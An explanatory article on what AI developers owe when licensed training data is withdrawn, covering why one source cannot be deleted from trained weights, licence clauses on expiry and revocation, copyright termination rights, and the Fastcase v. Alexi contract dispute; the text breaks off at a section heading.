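# What model developers owe when licensed training data is later withdrawn

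## How licensed works enter a model and how permission ends

AI developers license some of the text, images, music and databases they use to train models. A licence is permission to use a work or dataset on stated terms, usually in a contract. Sometimes that permission ends after the model has been trained. Suppose a publisher licenses its archive to a developer for three years. The developer trains a model on it in the first year and puts the model into service. The licence expires without renewal at the end of the third year, but customers still use the model every day. The publisher thinks it is now giving its archive away, while the developer thinks it owes nothing more because it paid for the right to train and trained while it had that right.

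In November 2024 the book publisher HarperCollins confirmed that it had licensed some of its older nonfiction titles to a technology company for training. Publishers Weekly (2024) reported that the deal lasts three years, includes only books whose authors opt in, and pays $5,000 a book, split evenly between author and publisher. The news agency AFP, which saw the company's offer letter, reported in Fortune (2024) that the company would pay to train a language model on the books "for up to three years". That wording could mean that the company must stop training on the books after three years, or that it must also stop using any model it has trained on them, which would be far more expensive.

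### From the publisher's files to a working model

Copying begins as soon as the publisher hands over its files. Developers move works between storage systems, convert them to other formats and sort them into subsets, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3*, a study of how companies train generative models. Some developers rely on other firms to collect and prepare datasets, so the first copy may sit on a contractor's machines.

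Developers prepare the files by filtering out poor material, removing duplicates and stripping out page furniture such as "next" buttons. This cleaning sometimes removes the name of the author or owner too, and a developer that has kept no other record of where each passage came from will struggle to find the publisher's archive when the licence ends. The developer then mixes the archive with other sources. The Pile, a well-known training dataset, samples from 22 collections and deliberately repeats documents from the ones its makers valued, so a single book can appear in the finished dataset several times. Software then turns the text into tokens, which are numbers standing for words, parts of words and punctuation. People can't read a tokenised book, but the same software can turn it back into text.

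Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that training is rarely a single event, since a developer can stop at any point, and either that developer or another company can continue with different data. Apple began training its language models on bulk web pages and added licensed data at later stages. Any checkpoint Apple saved before adding the licensed data would not be influenced by that data, so the order of training matters to a developer who later has to remove something.

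Developers may then build other models from the finished one. In fine-tuning, a developer trains the existing weights further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In distillation, a developer trains a second model on the outputs of the first. Neither process needs the publisher's archive, but both can pass on what the first model learned from it. The new models may also belong to someone else. After Meta released the weights of its Llama 3 models, Perplexity used them to build its Sonar model, and Nvidia used them to build its Nemotron models. Meta cannot delete those models or the copies of Llama 3 that others have downloaded. The hosting site Hugging Face counted more than six million downloads of one Llama 3 version in a single month.

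A retrieval system, by contrast, fetches stored documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model along with the question. The law firm Sidley's *Legal Implications in AI Development and Deployment* compares training data to a student's textbook and retrieved data (which lawyers often call grounding data) to the facts printed on the exam paper. A student who has read the textbook can take the exam without it, but can't answer the question without the facts. So a trained model generally keeps working after a licence expires, while a retrieval service can't use a source as soon as it loses access to it.

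| Stage | Does a copy of the work exist? | Can the developer simply delete it? |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered files and backups | Yes | Yes, once it has found them all, contractors' copies included |
| Cleaned and tokenised datasets | Yes, often several, mixed with other sources | Yes, if its records show which passages came from the licensor |
| Weights and checkpoints | Only of passages the model has memorised | No. It can delete a whole checkpoint, but not the work's share of one |
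| Fine-tuned and distilled descendants | Possibly, if memorised passages carried over | No, and other companies may hold them |
| Retrieval index | Yes, in most designs | Yes, and the system stops drawing on the work |

Many recent deals with news publishers concern the last row. Tobitt (2026) observed in *Who's suing AI and who's signing* that these deals commonly let a chatbot use articles as reference points for users' questions. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 AI licensing deals, sees training becoming less common in them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). A deal that covers only retrieval can end fairly cleanly. But some contracts cover both retrieval and training. News Corp's 2026 agreement with Meta reportedly covers both the Meta AI chatbot and model training, and anyone reading such a contract has to ask what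 happens to each use when permission ends.

### Why nobody can delete one source from the weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. A modern model has billions of them, and every source in the training data adjusts the same ones. The weights therefore have no separate record for each source, unlike a database, where a row can be deleted without changing the others.

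The U.S. Copyright Office illustrates this with a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". The network starts with random weights. During training it predicts each token from the tokens before it, software compares the prediction with the real text, and every weight moves slightly in the direction that would have made the right token likelier. After Jane Austen's sentence, "people" has become a little likelier to follow "there are few". Another training example, from a Lemony Snicket novel, begins "There are few sights sadder than a ruined book", and it pushes many of the same numbers towards "sights". In its simplest form each step is

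new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

where the gradient records, for every weight, how much the model's error on the current batch of examples would grow if that weight rose slightly.

The final weights are therefore the random starting numbers plus the sum of all the steps, but a developer cannot simply subtract the steps that came from the publisher's archive. A batch usually mixes examples from many sources, so few steps belong to the archive alone. More seriously, the software calculates each gradient from the weights produced by all the earlier steps, so without the archive every later step would have been different, including the steps on other people's works. The sure way to find out what the model would have been without the archive is to retrain it without the archive, and the expense of retraining is a large part of why these disputes are hard.

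Computer scientists call the data to be removed the forget set and the remaining data the retain set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give an example of how far a forget set's influence can reach. A developer trains a model on worked mathematical reasoning that it had no permission to use, and later has to remove that data. If the model stops answering the questions in the dataset, the removal appears to have worked. But the model may have learned from the dataset how to solve hard problems in general, and it may still be solving them without retrieving or quoting the original text.

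*Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) concludes from this that nobody can meaningfully withdraw consent after training unless the developer retrains the model completely. That seems right as a description of the mechanism, but the remaining influence may not always be worth fighting over. One novel among millions of books may have an effect too slight to measure, whereas a specialist archive that supplied most of the fine-tuning examples may be the reason customers buy the model.

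Memorisation is an exception to the rule that individual works cannot be recovered from a model's weights. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, say a model has memorised a piece of training data when someone could reconstruct from it a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. They distinguish this from regurgitation, when a model produces such a copy whether or not the user wanted one, and from extraction, when a user sets out to get one. Memorisation happens during training, and regurgitation, which may never occur, is a sign of it.

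Developers dispute that model weights contain works. Google told the U.S. Copyright Office that no copy of the training data is present in the model. OpenAI described weights as large strings of numbers that reflect statistical relationships, and called memorisation a rare bug. News publishers answered that if a model can produce an article nearly word for word, the effect is the same as keeping the article. Cooper and Grimmelmann seem to explain the mechanism better. In their account, a model learns patterns that range from very abstract to very specific, and a pattern that is specific enough is the text itself. How often that happens varies by model and has to be established with evidence. Repetition in the training data appears to be one cause, so a developer that pays for an archive because of its quality, and repeats it in the training data for the same reason, also makes the model more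 likely to memorise it.

*Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025) points out that a model can have memorised an example without ever showing it in its output. A developer who tests a few hundred prompts and sees no quotations has learned how the model responds to those prompts, but not whether it has memorised the work.

### Five ways to lose permission

Withdrawal here means any event that ends or disputes permission after training. These events differ in ways that affect what the developer owes.

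Permission can expire at the end of an agreed term, a date both sides know in advance. The Associated Press licensed part of its archive, going back to 1985, to OpenAI in 2023, and Engadget's *AP and OpenAI enter into two-year partnership to help train algorithmic models* gives the term as two years. *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), from the public relations agency Everything-PR, lists reported terms of three years for OpenAI's agreement with the German publisher Axel Springer and five for those with News Corp and Le Monde. The companies have not confirmed most of the figures in that list, but if the Axel Springer term is right, that licence, which dates from December 2023, ends in December 2026. Expiry need not lead to a dispute. OpenAI and the magazine publisher Future announced a deal in December 2024, and *OpenAI and Future renew strategic partnership on specialist content* (2026)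 reports its renewal.

Termination ends a licence early, usually for breach and after notice. A licence can specify which versions of a model the developer may train, whether it may sell the result or only use it internally, and whether fine-tuned versions are covered. Sidley advises companies to state these terms explicitly. A developer could breach them by, for example, licensing a database for internal research and then using it to train a product for paying customers. The dispute between the legal research companies Fastcase and Alexi, which a later section covers in detail, grew out of a data licence. The type of breach affects the argument from the opening case, because a developer that breached its licence by training on the data cannot claim it trained with permission, while one that only paid late still can.

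Revocation means that the licensor chooses to cancel the permission even though the user has done nothing wrong. A photographer might put pictures online with a note that anyone may train on them, then delete the note two years later. Whether deleting it ends the permission depends on what she granted. The standard Creative Commons licences, which many people use to share work freely, are irrevocable by their own terms. European privacy law, however, lets people withdraw their consent to the use of their personal data. If a work is merely open to read on the web, there may have been no permission to revoke. News publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft argue that they never gave an implied licence, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

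An opt-out can arrive after training even if the parties never had a contract. EU copyright law lets rights holders reserve their rights by stating that others may not use a work for text and data mining. Publishers often express their wishes in robots.txt, a file that asks automated crawlers to stay away from a site. Everything-PR reported that in May 2026 Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, changed its file to refuse all bots by default and allow only an approved list. An unapproved crawler that obeys the file will collect nothing new, but whatever it copied in April is still in the dataset and in any model trained on it. The parties may also dispute whether the owner had already objected. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), a study of image and text datasets from the web, found that owners used inconsistent channels to opt out and that collectors did not fully respect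 them.

The last kind is a defect in the licensor's own rights. Developers who downloaded the Pile, a free dataset, got both Wikipedia text, which is often under a Creative Commons licence, and Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source. Paid licences can have the same defect, because a publisher can license only the rights its authors gave it. The Bookseller reported concern that Taylor & Francis, Wiley and Oxford University Press had offered their authors no opt-out from AI deals, while Cambridge University Press asked 20,000 authors for permission. That concern is about consent and does not establish that any of the publishers lacked the rights they sold. Where a licensor did lack them, the true owner never gave permission, and the developer's best protection is a contractual promise from the supplier to cover its losses.

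### Three questions inside one dispute

When the publisher in the opening case demands its archive back, it may be asking for three things: that the developer delete the stored files, stop using the model trained on them, and not train the next model on the archive. A developer can owe one of these without owing the others. The stored files are copies that somebody can find and delete, and many contracts deal with them expressly. Deleting them doesn't change the model's weights, so a developer can fully comply with the wording of a deletion clause without its customers noticing any difference. Training on the archive again means copying it again, which requires either new permission or a legal rule that makes permission unnecessary.

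The line between using an existing model and training a new one is not always clear. Suppose a publisher licenses its archive to a developer for three years. In the fourth year, the developer could take the weights from the first year, fine-tune them on its own data and sell the result under a new name, without opening any file from the archive. The publisher would call this a new model built on its work, while the developer would call it an update to a model it already owns. A licence that says only "three years" supports either reading.

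## What a licence allows after it ends

If a term of "three years" leaves open whether the developer can keep its model, the rest of the licence may settle it. The relevant parts are best read in this order: the permitted purpose, the term, the termination and cure provisions, the return-or-destroy clause, the definition of derived data, and the survival clause. The purpose comes first because the later parts can only preserve rights the developer already had. If the publisher never allowed commercial training, even a broad survival clause won't let the developer keep a commercial model.

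### Reading the contract in order

The permitted purpose is what the developer may do with the archive. The law firm Proskauer (2025) advises parties to name each AI use separately, including pre-training, fine-tuning, retrieval and "inference serving", which means running the finished model for users. If a contract permits only "training", the publisher could argue that this covers the training run and nothing afterwards. That argument is hard to accept while the licence is in force, because a developer would have little reason to pay to train a model it couldn't use, but it becomes more plausible once the licence ends.

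A licence's term could limit access to the files, training on them, or use of the resulting model, and an end date alone doesn't show which. Sergei Tokmakov, a California lawyer, warns in Terms.Law's *AI Training Data Licensing* that if a licence simply ends, the developer is left with a model trained on data it can no longer claim rights to.

Termination and cure provisions set out who may end the licence early, on what grounds, and whether the other side gets time to fix a breach. A developer that misses a payment can cure the breach by paying, but one that used the archive to train a model the licence did not cover may have no cure except to withdraw that model, because deleting the files does not change the model's weights.

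Return-or-destroy clauses deal with copies. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, described one in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010). Players of the online game World of Warcraft had to destroy their copies and uninstall the software when their licence ended, but didn't have to return anything. A similar clause in a training licence plainly covers the stored files and tokenised datasets. It covers the model's weights only if "copies" includes passages the model has memorised, or if the clause extends to things derived from the archive.

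The definition of derived data can therefore determine whether the developer has to delete the model. If the contract defines it as "any data, model or weights created using the Licensed Materials" and the destruction clause covers derived data, the developer has to delete the model. If the same definition appears in a clause giving the developer ownership of derived data, the developer has a strong case for keeping the model. Proskauer notes that licensors often want to own derived works, or to let the licensee use them only internally, although making such works is usually the purpose of a generative AI deal.

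A survival clause lists the rights and duties that continue after a contract ends, which may not include the permission to use the work. Version 4.0 of the Creative Commons licences says that "Sections 1, 5, 6, 7, and 8 survive termination". Those sections contain the definitions, the disclaimer of liability and the rules on termination and interpretation. The permission to copy is in section 2, which is not on the list. A user whose licence terminates therefore loses the right to use the work, but the disclaimer still protects the owner.

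Here are three invented versions of the publisher's contract. Each contains the quoted sentence and nothing else about what happens at the end.

| Invented clause | Model trained in year one | Archive files | Next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Developer receives a perpetual licence to use all models trained during the term." | The developer may keep using it | The developer may not use them for new training | Needs new permission |
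| "On expiry, all use of the Licensed Materials and anything derived from them shall cease." | The developer must take it out of service | The developer must stop using them, though the clause does not expressly require deletion | Needs new permission |
| "This licence lasts three years." | Disputed | The developer has no contractual right to go on copying them | Needs new permission |

("New permission" assumes that no rule of copyright law makes permission unnecessary.)

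Without the words "and anything derived from them" in the second clause, "use" could reasonably be read in two ways. The developer could argue that a finished model doesn't use the archive at all. Creative Commons' *Copyright and Generative AI* (2026) gives this argument some technical support, stating that a model usually accesses its training dataset only during initial training. The publisher would answer that the developer is still selling what it got from the archive, and that a clause stopping only the use of files nobody opens any more would be almost worthless.

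The first clause has gaps too. A "perpetual" licence has no end date, but it may still be open to termination for breach, so a careful developer would also ask for the word "irrevocable". It is also unclear whether a version fine-tuned in the fourth year counts as a model "trained during the term".

### When the owner can change its mind

If the contract doesn't deal with revocation, an owner's right to revoke a licence in the United States usually depends on whether the user gave anything in return. An owner who gave permission for free can generally revoke it, but one who accepted payment generally can't, except in the ways the contract allows. Otherwise, the user would have paid for permission the owner could withdraw the next day. This rule protects a paying developer from revocation but doesn't extend the licence's term.

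A photographer who posts a note saying that anyone may train on her pictures is probably free to delete it and refuse further copying. Revocation generally applies only to future copying, so copies a developer made while the note was up don't retroactively become unlawful. A developer that spent heavily in reliance on the note might also ask a court to hold her to it, an argument called estoppel.

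A permission granted without payment may still not count as free. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit, another US appeals court, considered model-railway software that Robert Jacobsen gave away under an open-source licence, which required users to credit the source and mark their changes. The judges wrote that there can be economic consideration even when no money changes hands, because the owner may gain reputation, market share or free improvements. They were deciding whether Jacobsen could enforce his terms, not whether he could revoke them. But a developer that had complied with similar terms could use the same reasoning to argue that it had given something in return for its permission.

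A licence may also have no end date. Under section 203 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code, a covered grant that doesn't specify a duration lasts for the full term of copyright unless the author terminates it under that section. This helps a developer who dealt directly with an author. But the section doesn't cover grants made by publishers, and state contract law may let either side end an open-ended agreement by giving notice.

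### Conditions and covenants

Breaking a licence term always risks a claim for breach of contract. Whether it also infringes copyright depends on whether the term is a condition, which limits what the owner has permitted, or a covenant, which is a promise made alongside the permission.

The difference can be worth a lot of money. In *MDY*, the Ninth Circuit said that contract damages are generally limited to the owner's actual loss. An owner who sues for copyright infringement can recover its losses and the infringer's profits, or statutory damages of up to $150,000 a work, and can also seek an injunction and the seizure of infringing articles. The owner can also bring copyright claims against people who never signed the contract. This matters for models because a company that downloads and fine-tunes another developer's weights has usually made no promise to the publisher.

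MDY sold Glider, a program that automatically played the early levels of World of Warcraft for its users. By September 2008, it had sold about 120,000 licences for $3.5 million. Blizzard, the game's maker, prohibited such programs in its terms of use. It argued that players who ran Glider exceeded their licence, so the copy of the game that their computers made in memory each time they played was an infringement. The lower court agreed, but the Ninth Circuit reversed for two reasons. First, nothing in the terms made the licence depend on obeying the ban, and courts applying Delaware law, which governed the contract, prefer to read an ambiguous term as a covenant rather than a condition, because a condition can cost someone their rights entirely. Second, the court required the broken term to be connected to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution, and Glider neither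 altered nor copied the game. The judges reasoned that without this requirement, a software company could turn any behaviour it disliked into copyright infringement by making the licence conditional on avoiding it.

An example from case law is a licence that lets someone make one copy of a book on the understanding that they won't read the last ten pages. Making a hundred copies would infringe copyright, but making one copy and reading to the end would only break the contract, because copyright doesn't control reading.

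Jacobsen won on the same distinction. His licence let people copy and modify the software "provided that" they did certain things, and under California law those words typically create a condition. Matthew Katzer's company had used the files in a commercial product without the required notices. The Federal Circuit held that the terms were enforceable conditions and sent the case back to the lower court to reconsider an injunction.

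A training licence might contain three sentences that look much alike:

- "Developer may copy the Archive solely to train Model A." If the developer trains Model B, it copies the archive outside the scope of the licence, and the publisher has a copyright claim (subject to defences such as fair use).
- "Developer shall report its use of the Archive every quarter." A missed report is a breach of contract and no more.
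- "Developer shall stop offering Model A when the term ends." This is phrased as a promise. Even if the publisher rewrites it as a condition, it still has to connect running Model A with copying, adapting or distributing the archive.

For the third sentence, the publisher's position depends heavily on memorisation. If it can show that the weights contain passages from its books, it can argue that the developer is reproducing or distributing them. If it can't, *MDY* suggests that the publisher has a contract claim against the developer and probably no claim against anyone who later receives or uses the model. That case concerned a game, though, and it is unsettled how its test applies to a promise to switch off a model.

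The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that a licensee who keeps using a work without making the required payments "arguably" infringes copyright. Payment has no direct link to copying, but the court treated it as a special case because it is central to every commercial licence. A developer that stops paying instalments but keeps training on the data therefore runs a greater risk of infringement than one that fails to send a quarterly report.

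### Old grants and new technology

Many licences for text and data predate generative AI, and the people who drafted them had no reason to mention it. American courts have faced similar problems with earlier technologies. The most useful cases arose when film studios began selling videocassettes of films whose music they had licensed years earlier. Two appeals courts disagreed about whether such licences covered videocassettes.

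Herbert Cohen licensed a song in 1969 for the film *Medium Cool*. The licence allowed exhibition in cinemas and "by means of television", and reserved all other rights to him. Paramount later sold about 2,725 videocassettes of the film. In *Cohen v. Paramount Pictures Corp* (1988), the Ninth Circuit held that the licence did not cover these sales. The judges said that television needs a broadcaster who chooses what to show, while a cassette lets viewers choose what to watch and when. More importantly, home video recorders were unknown in 1969, so Cohen could not have bargained over them and the original licensee could not have paid for them. The judges also gave weight to the reservation of rights and to the purpose of copyright law, which they took to be encouraging authors. They distinguished earlier cases in which the licence covered methods "now or hereafter known".

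The composer Igor Stravinsky licensed *The Rite of Spring* to Disney in 1939 for $6,000, and Disney used it in *Fantasia*. The film's 1991 video release brought in more than $360 million. In *Boosey & Hawkes Music Publishers, Ltd. v. The Walt Disney Company* (1998), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that the basic grant included video. It rejected *Cohen*'s preference for authors and applied "neutral principles of contract interpretation". If the words more reasonably include the new use than exclude it, the party that wants an exception should have written one. The court said that looking for the parties' intentions was unlikely to help, because they weren't thinking about the new use. Stravinsky had reserved all rights not granted, but the court called that a truism, since it didn't show what he had granted. The case still went back for trial, partly over a separate condition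 about licensed theatres.

The decisions differ a little less than they seem to. Both licences allowed recording in any "manner, medium [or] form", but only Cohen's listed the places where the film could appear. Disney also had unrefuted evidence that a small market for watching films at home already existed in 1939. A court could follow the Second Circuit's method and still rule for Cohen on the wording of his contract.

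Suppose that in 2016 a publisher gave a software company a ten-year right "to copy the Archive in any form and analyse it by computer to improve its language products", reserving all other rights. In 2023 the company used the archive to train a chatbot. Citing *Cohen*, the publisher would argue that neither side in 2016 set a price for a product that writes its own articles, and that the publisher had reserved that use. Citing *Boosey*, the company would reply that training is analysis by computer and that a chatbot is a language product. It could add that the use was foreseeable because researchers were already training neural networks to predict text in 2016. The company would probably win in New York. It could lose in California, where many AI developers are based, although it could point out that its licence has no restrictive list like the one in *Cohen*.

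A neutral reading won't always favour the developer. Fastcase and Alexi, for example, are disputing a grant for "internal research purposes". The ordinary meaning of that phrase gives the owner some support, since a chatbot for paying customers isn't obviously internal. Proskauer regards it as an open question whether a court should read their 2021 contract narrowly because it predates general awareness of generative AI.

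If the developer wins this argument, its use is permitted, but not necessarily permanently. Stravinsky's grant was irrevocable, but the company in the example still has to deal with the end of its ten-year licence.

### Creative Commons and other public licences

Version 4.0 of the Creative Commons licences avoids several of these disputes. The grant is irrevocable and covers media and formats "whether now known or hereafter created". The text also states that the owner grants the rights in return for the user's acceptance of the conditions and the benefits of making the work available. Users can cite this exchange against the argument that a free permission is revocable.

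Owners can still stop offering a work under the licence, or start offering it on other terms, but this doesn't end licences already granted. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Can You Revoke a Creative Commons License* (2022) describes how the owner's ability to change the offer complicates the simple answer that such licences last for ever. If the photographer had used a Creative Commons licence instead of her own note, a developer that downloaded her pictures in time could keep relying on it after she took them down.

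A developer may have trouble proving that a work was under the licence when the work was collected. Techdirt's *Why Using Creative Commons Licensed Materials Is Not As Easy* reports that users of the photo site Flickr could change the licence on all their pictures with one click, leaving no proof of the earlier terms. A developer that collects millions of images should therefore store the licence and the date with each one. The standard licence text also disclaims any warranty of title, so the developer bears the risk that whoever posted a photograph didn't own it.

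Irrevocability protects only users who comply. If a user breaks the terms, the licence terminates automatically, though it is reinstated if the user fixes the violation within 30 days of discovering it. What counts as a violation in AI training depends on which licence the owner chose. According to Creative Commons' guidance on AI training, the duties to credit the author and to share adaptations under the same licence, and the ban on adaptations, apply only when someone shares the work or an adaptation publicly. The ban on commercial use applies to every use that needs copyright permission, including copying for training. If an exception such as fair use allows the copying, none of the licence terms apply.

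A company that trains a commercial model on photographs licensed for non-commercial use may have lost its licence on the first day, if it needed one. It is hard to see how the company could cure the violation within 30 days. If it deleted the photographs, the model would remain in commercial use, and the owner could argue that the violation was continuing. *Generative AI and Creative Commons Licences* examines whether share-alike terms extend to trained models, and identifies the tracing of protected material in a model as one of the main obstacles. Unless an owner can show that the developer has shared her work or an adaptation of it, she can't easily show that the developer had to share the model on the same terms.

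### Ending a grant after 35 years in the United States

Some laws let authors take back rights they have contracted away. Under section 203 of the U.S. Copyright Act, an author can terminate a licence or transfer that they made on or after 1 January 1978, and cannot give up this right in advance. Congress wanted to protect authors who had sold their rights before anyone could tell what the work was worth. The author, or certain heirs, must choose a termination date within a five-year window that normally opens 35 years after the grant. They must serve notice between two and ten years before that date and record the notice with the Copyright Office. The right doesn't apply to works made for hire, which typically include articles by a newspaper's staff.

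An author who signed a training licence in 2024 would have to wait until 2059 to terminate it under US law, long after a three-year deal had expired. Authors may be able to terminate old publishing contracts sooner. For a grant that covers publication, the termination window opens 35 years after publication or 40 years after signing, whichever is earlier. If a novelist signed with a publisher in 1990 and the book came out in 1991, the window opens in 2026, and a notice served in 2027 could take effect in 2029. The publisher would then lose the US rights behind any AI licence it had sold for that book, but would keep any rights it held under foreign law.

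Congress made an exception for existing derivative works. A derivative work prepared before termination "may continue to be utilized under the terms of the grant", but nobody may use the old grant to prepare new ones. In an example from the House of Representatives' report on the law, cinemas can keep showing a film based on a play after the playwright terminates the grant, but the studio can't remake it. In a dispute over royalties from a song, the U.S. Supreme Court treated sound recordings as derivative works under a parallel provision and held that the music publisher kept its contractual share of the income from them. A developer that relied on the exception would presumably have to keep making any payments its licence required.

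No court has decided whether a trained model qualifies for this exception. The statute defines a derivative work as one based on earlier works, such as a translation or film version, and includes any form in which a work may be "recast, transformed, or adapted". A developer could argue that training transforms the novel into another form, and that a model able to reproduce passages or continue the story draws on the novel's expression. The argument also fits the exception's purpose, which is to protect people who invested in a new product while they had permission.

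The second view is that a model's weights are not a derivative work of the books it was trained on. A derivative work normally has to incorporate some of the original's protected expression, and most of what a model learns from one novel, apart from memorised passages, consists of patterns too general for copyright to protect. An automatic calculation also produces the weights, so it is doubtful that they are a "work" of human authorship at all. This view seems the stronger one for a typical model trained on millions of books, but it is weaker for a model fine-tuned on one author's novels to imitate them.

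The parties would have to be careful with these arguments, because each may want to argue the opposite in an infringement case. A developer that has always denied that its model contains anyone's work would now be claiming that the model is an adaptation of the novel. The developer may not need the exception if the model contains none of the novel's protected expression, because running it would then probably require no copyright permission. The developer is worst off if a court finds that the model holds memorised copies but isn't a derivative work, since it would then need permission for the copies and have no exception to rely on. Even a developer that qualified for the exception could not make new derivative works, and an author could argue that the next round of fine-tuning creates one.

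The exception doesn't apply when a contract merely expires. In a 1990 case about Alfred Hitchcock's *Rear Window*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the film's owners infringed the copyright in the underlying short story by continuing to distribute the film in the story's second copyright term. The film had been made lawfully, but its owners had no permission to use the story in that second term. A publisher could use that case against a developer whose licence has expired, but would first have to show that the model, like the film, contains the work.

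### Withdrawal in France and Germany

French law gives authors a right to withdraw a work even after assigning the rights and publishing it. According to the translation in French Business Law's *Article L121-4*, the author must first compensate the assignee for any harm the withdrawal causes. An author who later decides to publish must first offer the rights to the original assignee on the original terms.

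Germany's Copyright Act, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation, has two rights of this kind. Section 41 applies when a licensee with exclusive rights fails to use them. It will seldom affect AI training, because developers usually take non-exclusive licences and a developer that has trained a model has used its rights. Section 42, which is more relevant, lets an author revoke a licence if the work no longer reflects their convictions and they can't reasonably be expected to accept its continued use. A novelist who has come to reject the politics of an early book might try to use it, but a publisher that only wants a better price could not. An author who revokes has to pay appropriate compensation, covering at least the licensee's expenses up to that point.

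Legislators wrote these provisions long before generative AI, and it is unclear whether withdrawal would apply to an already trained model. If withdrawal only stops future copying, the developer loses one book from its next dataset, and the French author may owe little. If it also requires the developer to remove the book's influence from the existing model, the author might have to compensate the developer for the cost of retraining before the withdrawal took effect, which few authors could afford.

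## Two disputes over legal data: Fastcase v. Alexi and Clio v. ROSS

Two American lawsuits concern AI companies whose supply of licensed data has stopped. Both involve collections of court decisions that now belong to Clio, which sells software for running law firms. In the first, Clio's subsidiary Fastcase wants a former licensee, Alexi, to destroy the models it built with the data. In the second, Clio only wants a ruling that it doesn't have to send ROSS Intelligence any more data.

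Nobody owns copyright in the text of an American court decision. A publisher like Fastcase sells the work of collecting decisions, tagging them and putting them in a consistent format. Fastcase therefore sued for breach of contract, trademark infringement and misappropriation of trade secrets, rather than copyright infringement. It claimed the structure of its collection as the trade secret. The wording of the contract matters even more here than it would for a licence of novels.

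### How Alexi lost its data

Alexi, a Toronto company that used AI to help write legal research memos, approached Fastcase in October 2021. According to Fastcase's *Complaint* (2025), Alexi was then selling memos for about $225 to $300 each, and its staff lawyers reviewed every one before delivery. The companies signed a licence on 6 December 2021.

Fastcase gave Alexi a perpetual licence, but only for "internal research purposes". The same clause bans use "for commercial purposes or for any purpose which is competitive with Fastcase". Alexi also agreed not to "sell, license, publish, copy, or otherwise distribute" any of the data without written consent, and these restrictions survive termination. Either company could terminate if the other committed a material breach and didn't cure it within 30 days of written notice. Fastcase had to send Alexi new decisions every day. The agreement's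 first term runs to 31 December 2026, so this daily supply could end after five years even though the licence had no end date.

Alexi used the data for both training and retrieval. Alexi's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a search system that the company developed using legal questions paired with passages that answered them. When a customer asked a question, the system found relevant passages in the Fastcase decisions, and Alexi turned them into a memo. In 2022 this usually took several hours because people checked the memo. In October 2023 Alexi launched Instant Memos, which software wrote without human review, generally within 200 seconds. It added a chat product in February 2024 and a fuller chat platform, Advanced Legal Reasoning, in January 2025.

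On 27 October 2025 the legal technology company vLex, which had merged with Fastcase in 2023, sent Alexi a notice of breach on Fastcase's behalf, objecting to commercial and competitive use of the data. Alexi's lawyers replied on 3 November that the agreement was never meant to stop Alexi using the data as source material for its generative AI product. They wrote that this use was "exactly what Alexi was paying Fastcase nearly a quarter million dollars for annually". (Alexi's later brief gives the fee as $240,000.) Fastcase terminated the licence and sued on 26 November, and stopped the daily updates on 3 December.

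Alexi asked for a temporary restraining order, a short-term emergency order that would have restored its access to Fastcase's data. Judge Richard Leon refused on 18 December. LawSites' *Court Denies Alexi's Emergency Motion to Restore Access to Fastcase Data* (2025) reports that he found the claimed harm "primarily economic" and too speculative, and did not consider who was likely to win. A company that complains of financial loss generally has to show that the loss can't be calculated or that it threatens the company's survival. Fastcase had argued that Alexi could get court decisions elsewhere, since LexisNexis licenses them to the AI company Harvey, and that Alexi didn't want to pay more than its old "bargain-basement price". A developer that depends on a licensor with no competitors might have a better chance of an emergency order, but it would still need solid evidence of harm.

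Alexi later withdrew its request for a longer injunction and asked the judge to settle the contract dispute quickly instead.

### What the contract allowed

In June 2026 both sides moved for partial summary judgment, asking the judge to decide the contract claims without a trial. They redacted much of what they filed, but their main arguments are public.

Fastcase (2026) argues that "internal research" means research by Alexi's own team. Under the old service, Alexi's staff did the research and sent the customer a finished memo. On the chat platform, customers ask questions, read the answers and refine their searches themselves. Fastcase argues that the word "internal" would mean nothing if it covered all research run on Alexi's software.

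Alexi replies that only its own software has ever queried the data and that customers can't search it. The agreement doesn't mention human researchers. Fastcase supplied raw files designed for software, and it provided Alexi's lawyers with separate logins to its website for $95 a month. Alexi says it would have made no sense to pay for the files if only people could use them.

Alexi seems to have the better argument about automation, because the clause doesn't require a person and Alexi had advertised an AI platform since 2019. Whether the chat platform is internal is less clear. Fastcase accepts that customers also asked the questions under the old service, and Alexi says they could always ask follow-up questions, so the difference may largely be speed. But speed can change what a product replaces. Lawyers who wait hours for a memo still need another way to look things up, and they may stop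 needing it if answers come in seconds.

The ban on "commercial purposes" can't cover every commercial use, because Alexi sold memos from the beginning and Fastcase accepts that the licence was for those memos. Alexi therefore reads the ban as barring only the sale or sublicensing of the data itself. Fastcase answers that a paid research subscription is plainly commercial, whether or not the earlier memos were.

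Before the companies signed, Fastcase told Alexi that it couldn't sell the data in bulk or offer the content through a "traditional legal research product like Fastcase". Alexi's chief executive, Mark Doble, replied that this suited the company perfectly. Both companies cite this exchange, Fastcase as a warning not to build any commercial research product with the data and Alexi as an explanation of how narrow the ban is. The word "traditional" helps Alexi, since Fastcase would hardly have needed it if it meant every kind of research product.

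Fastcase has a stronger argument about competition. In March 2024 Doble wrote on LinkedIn that Alexi was "increasingly a legitimate alternative to incumbent legal research providers". Alexi responds that Fastcase offers a keyword-search database, whereas Alexi provides written analysis, and that Fastcase hasn't identified a single subscriber it lost to Alexi. Clio and vLex sell AI research tools, but they never signed the 2021 agreement, and Alexi says Fastcase isn't relying on competition with those tools. Even so, products that work differently can compete for the same customer, since a law firm may care more about getting a reliable answer than about how it searches.

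### Displaying the cases

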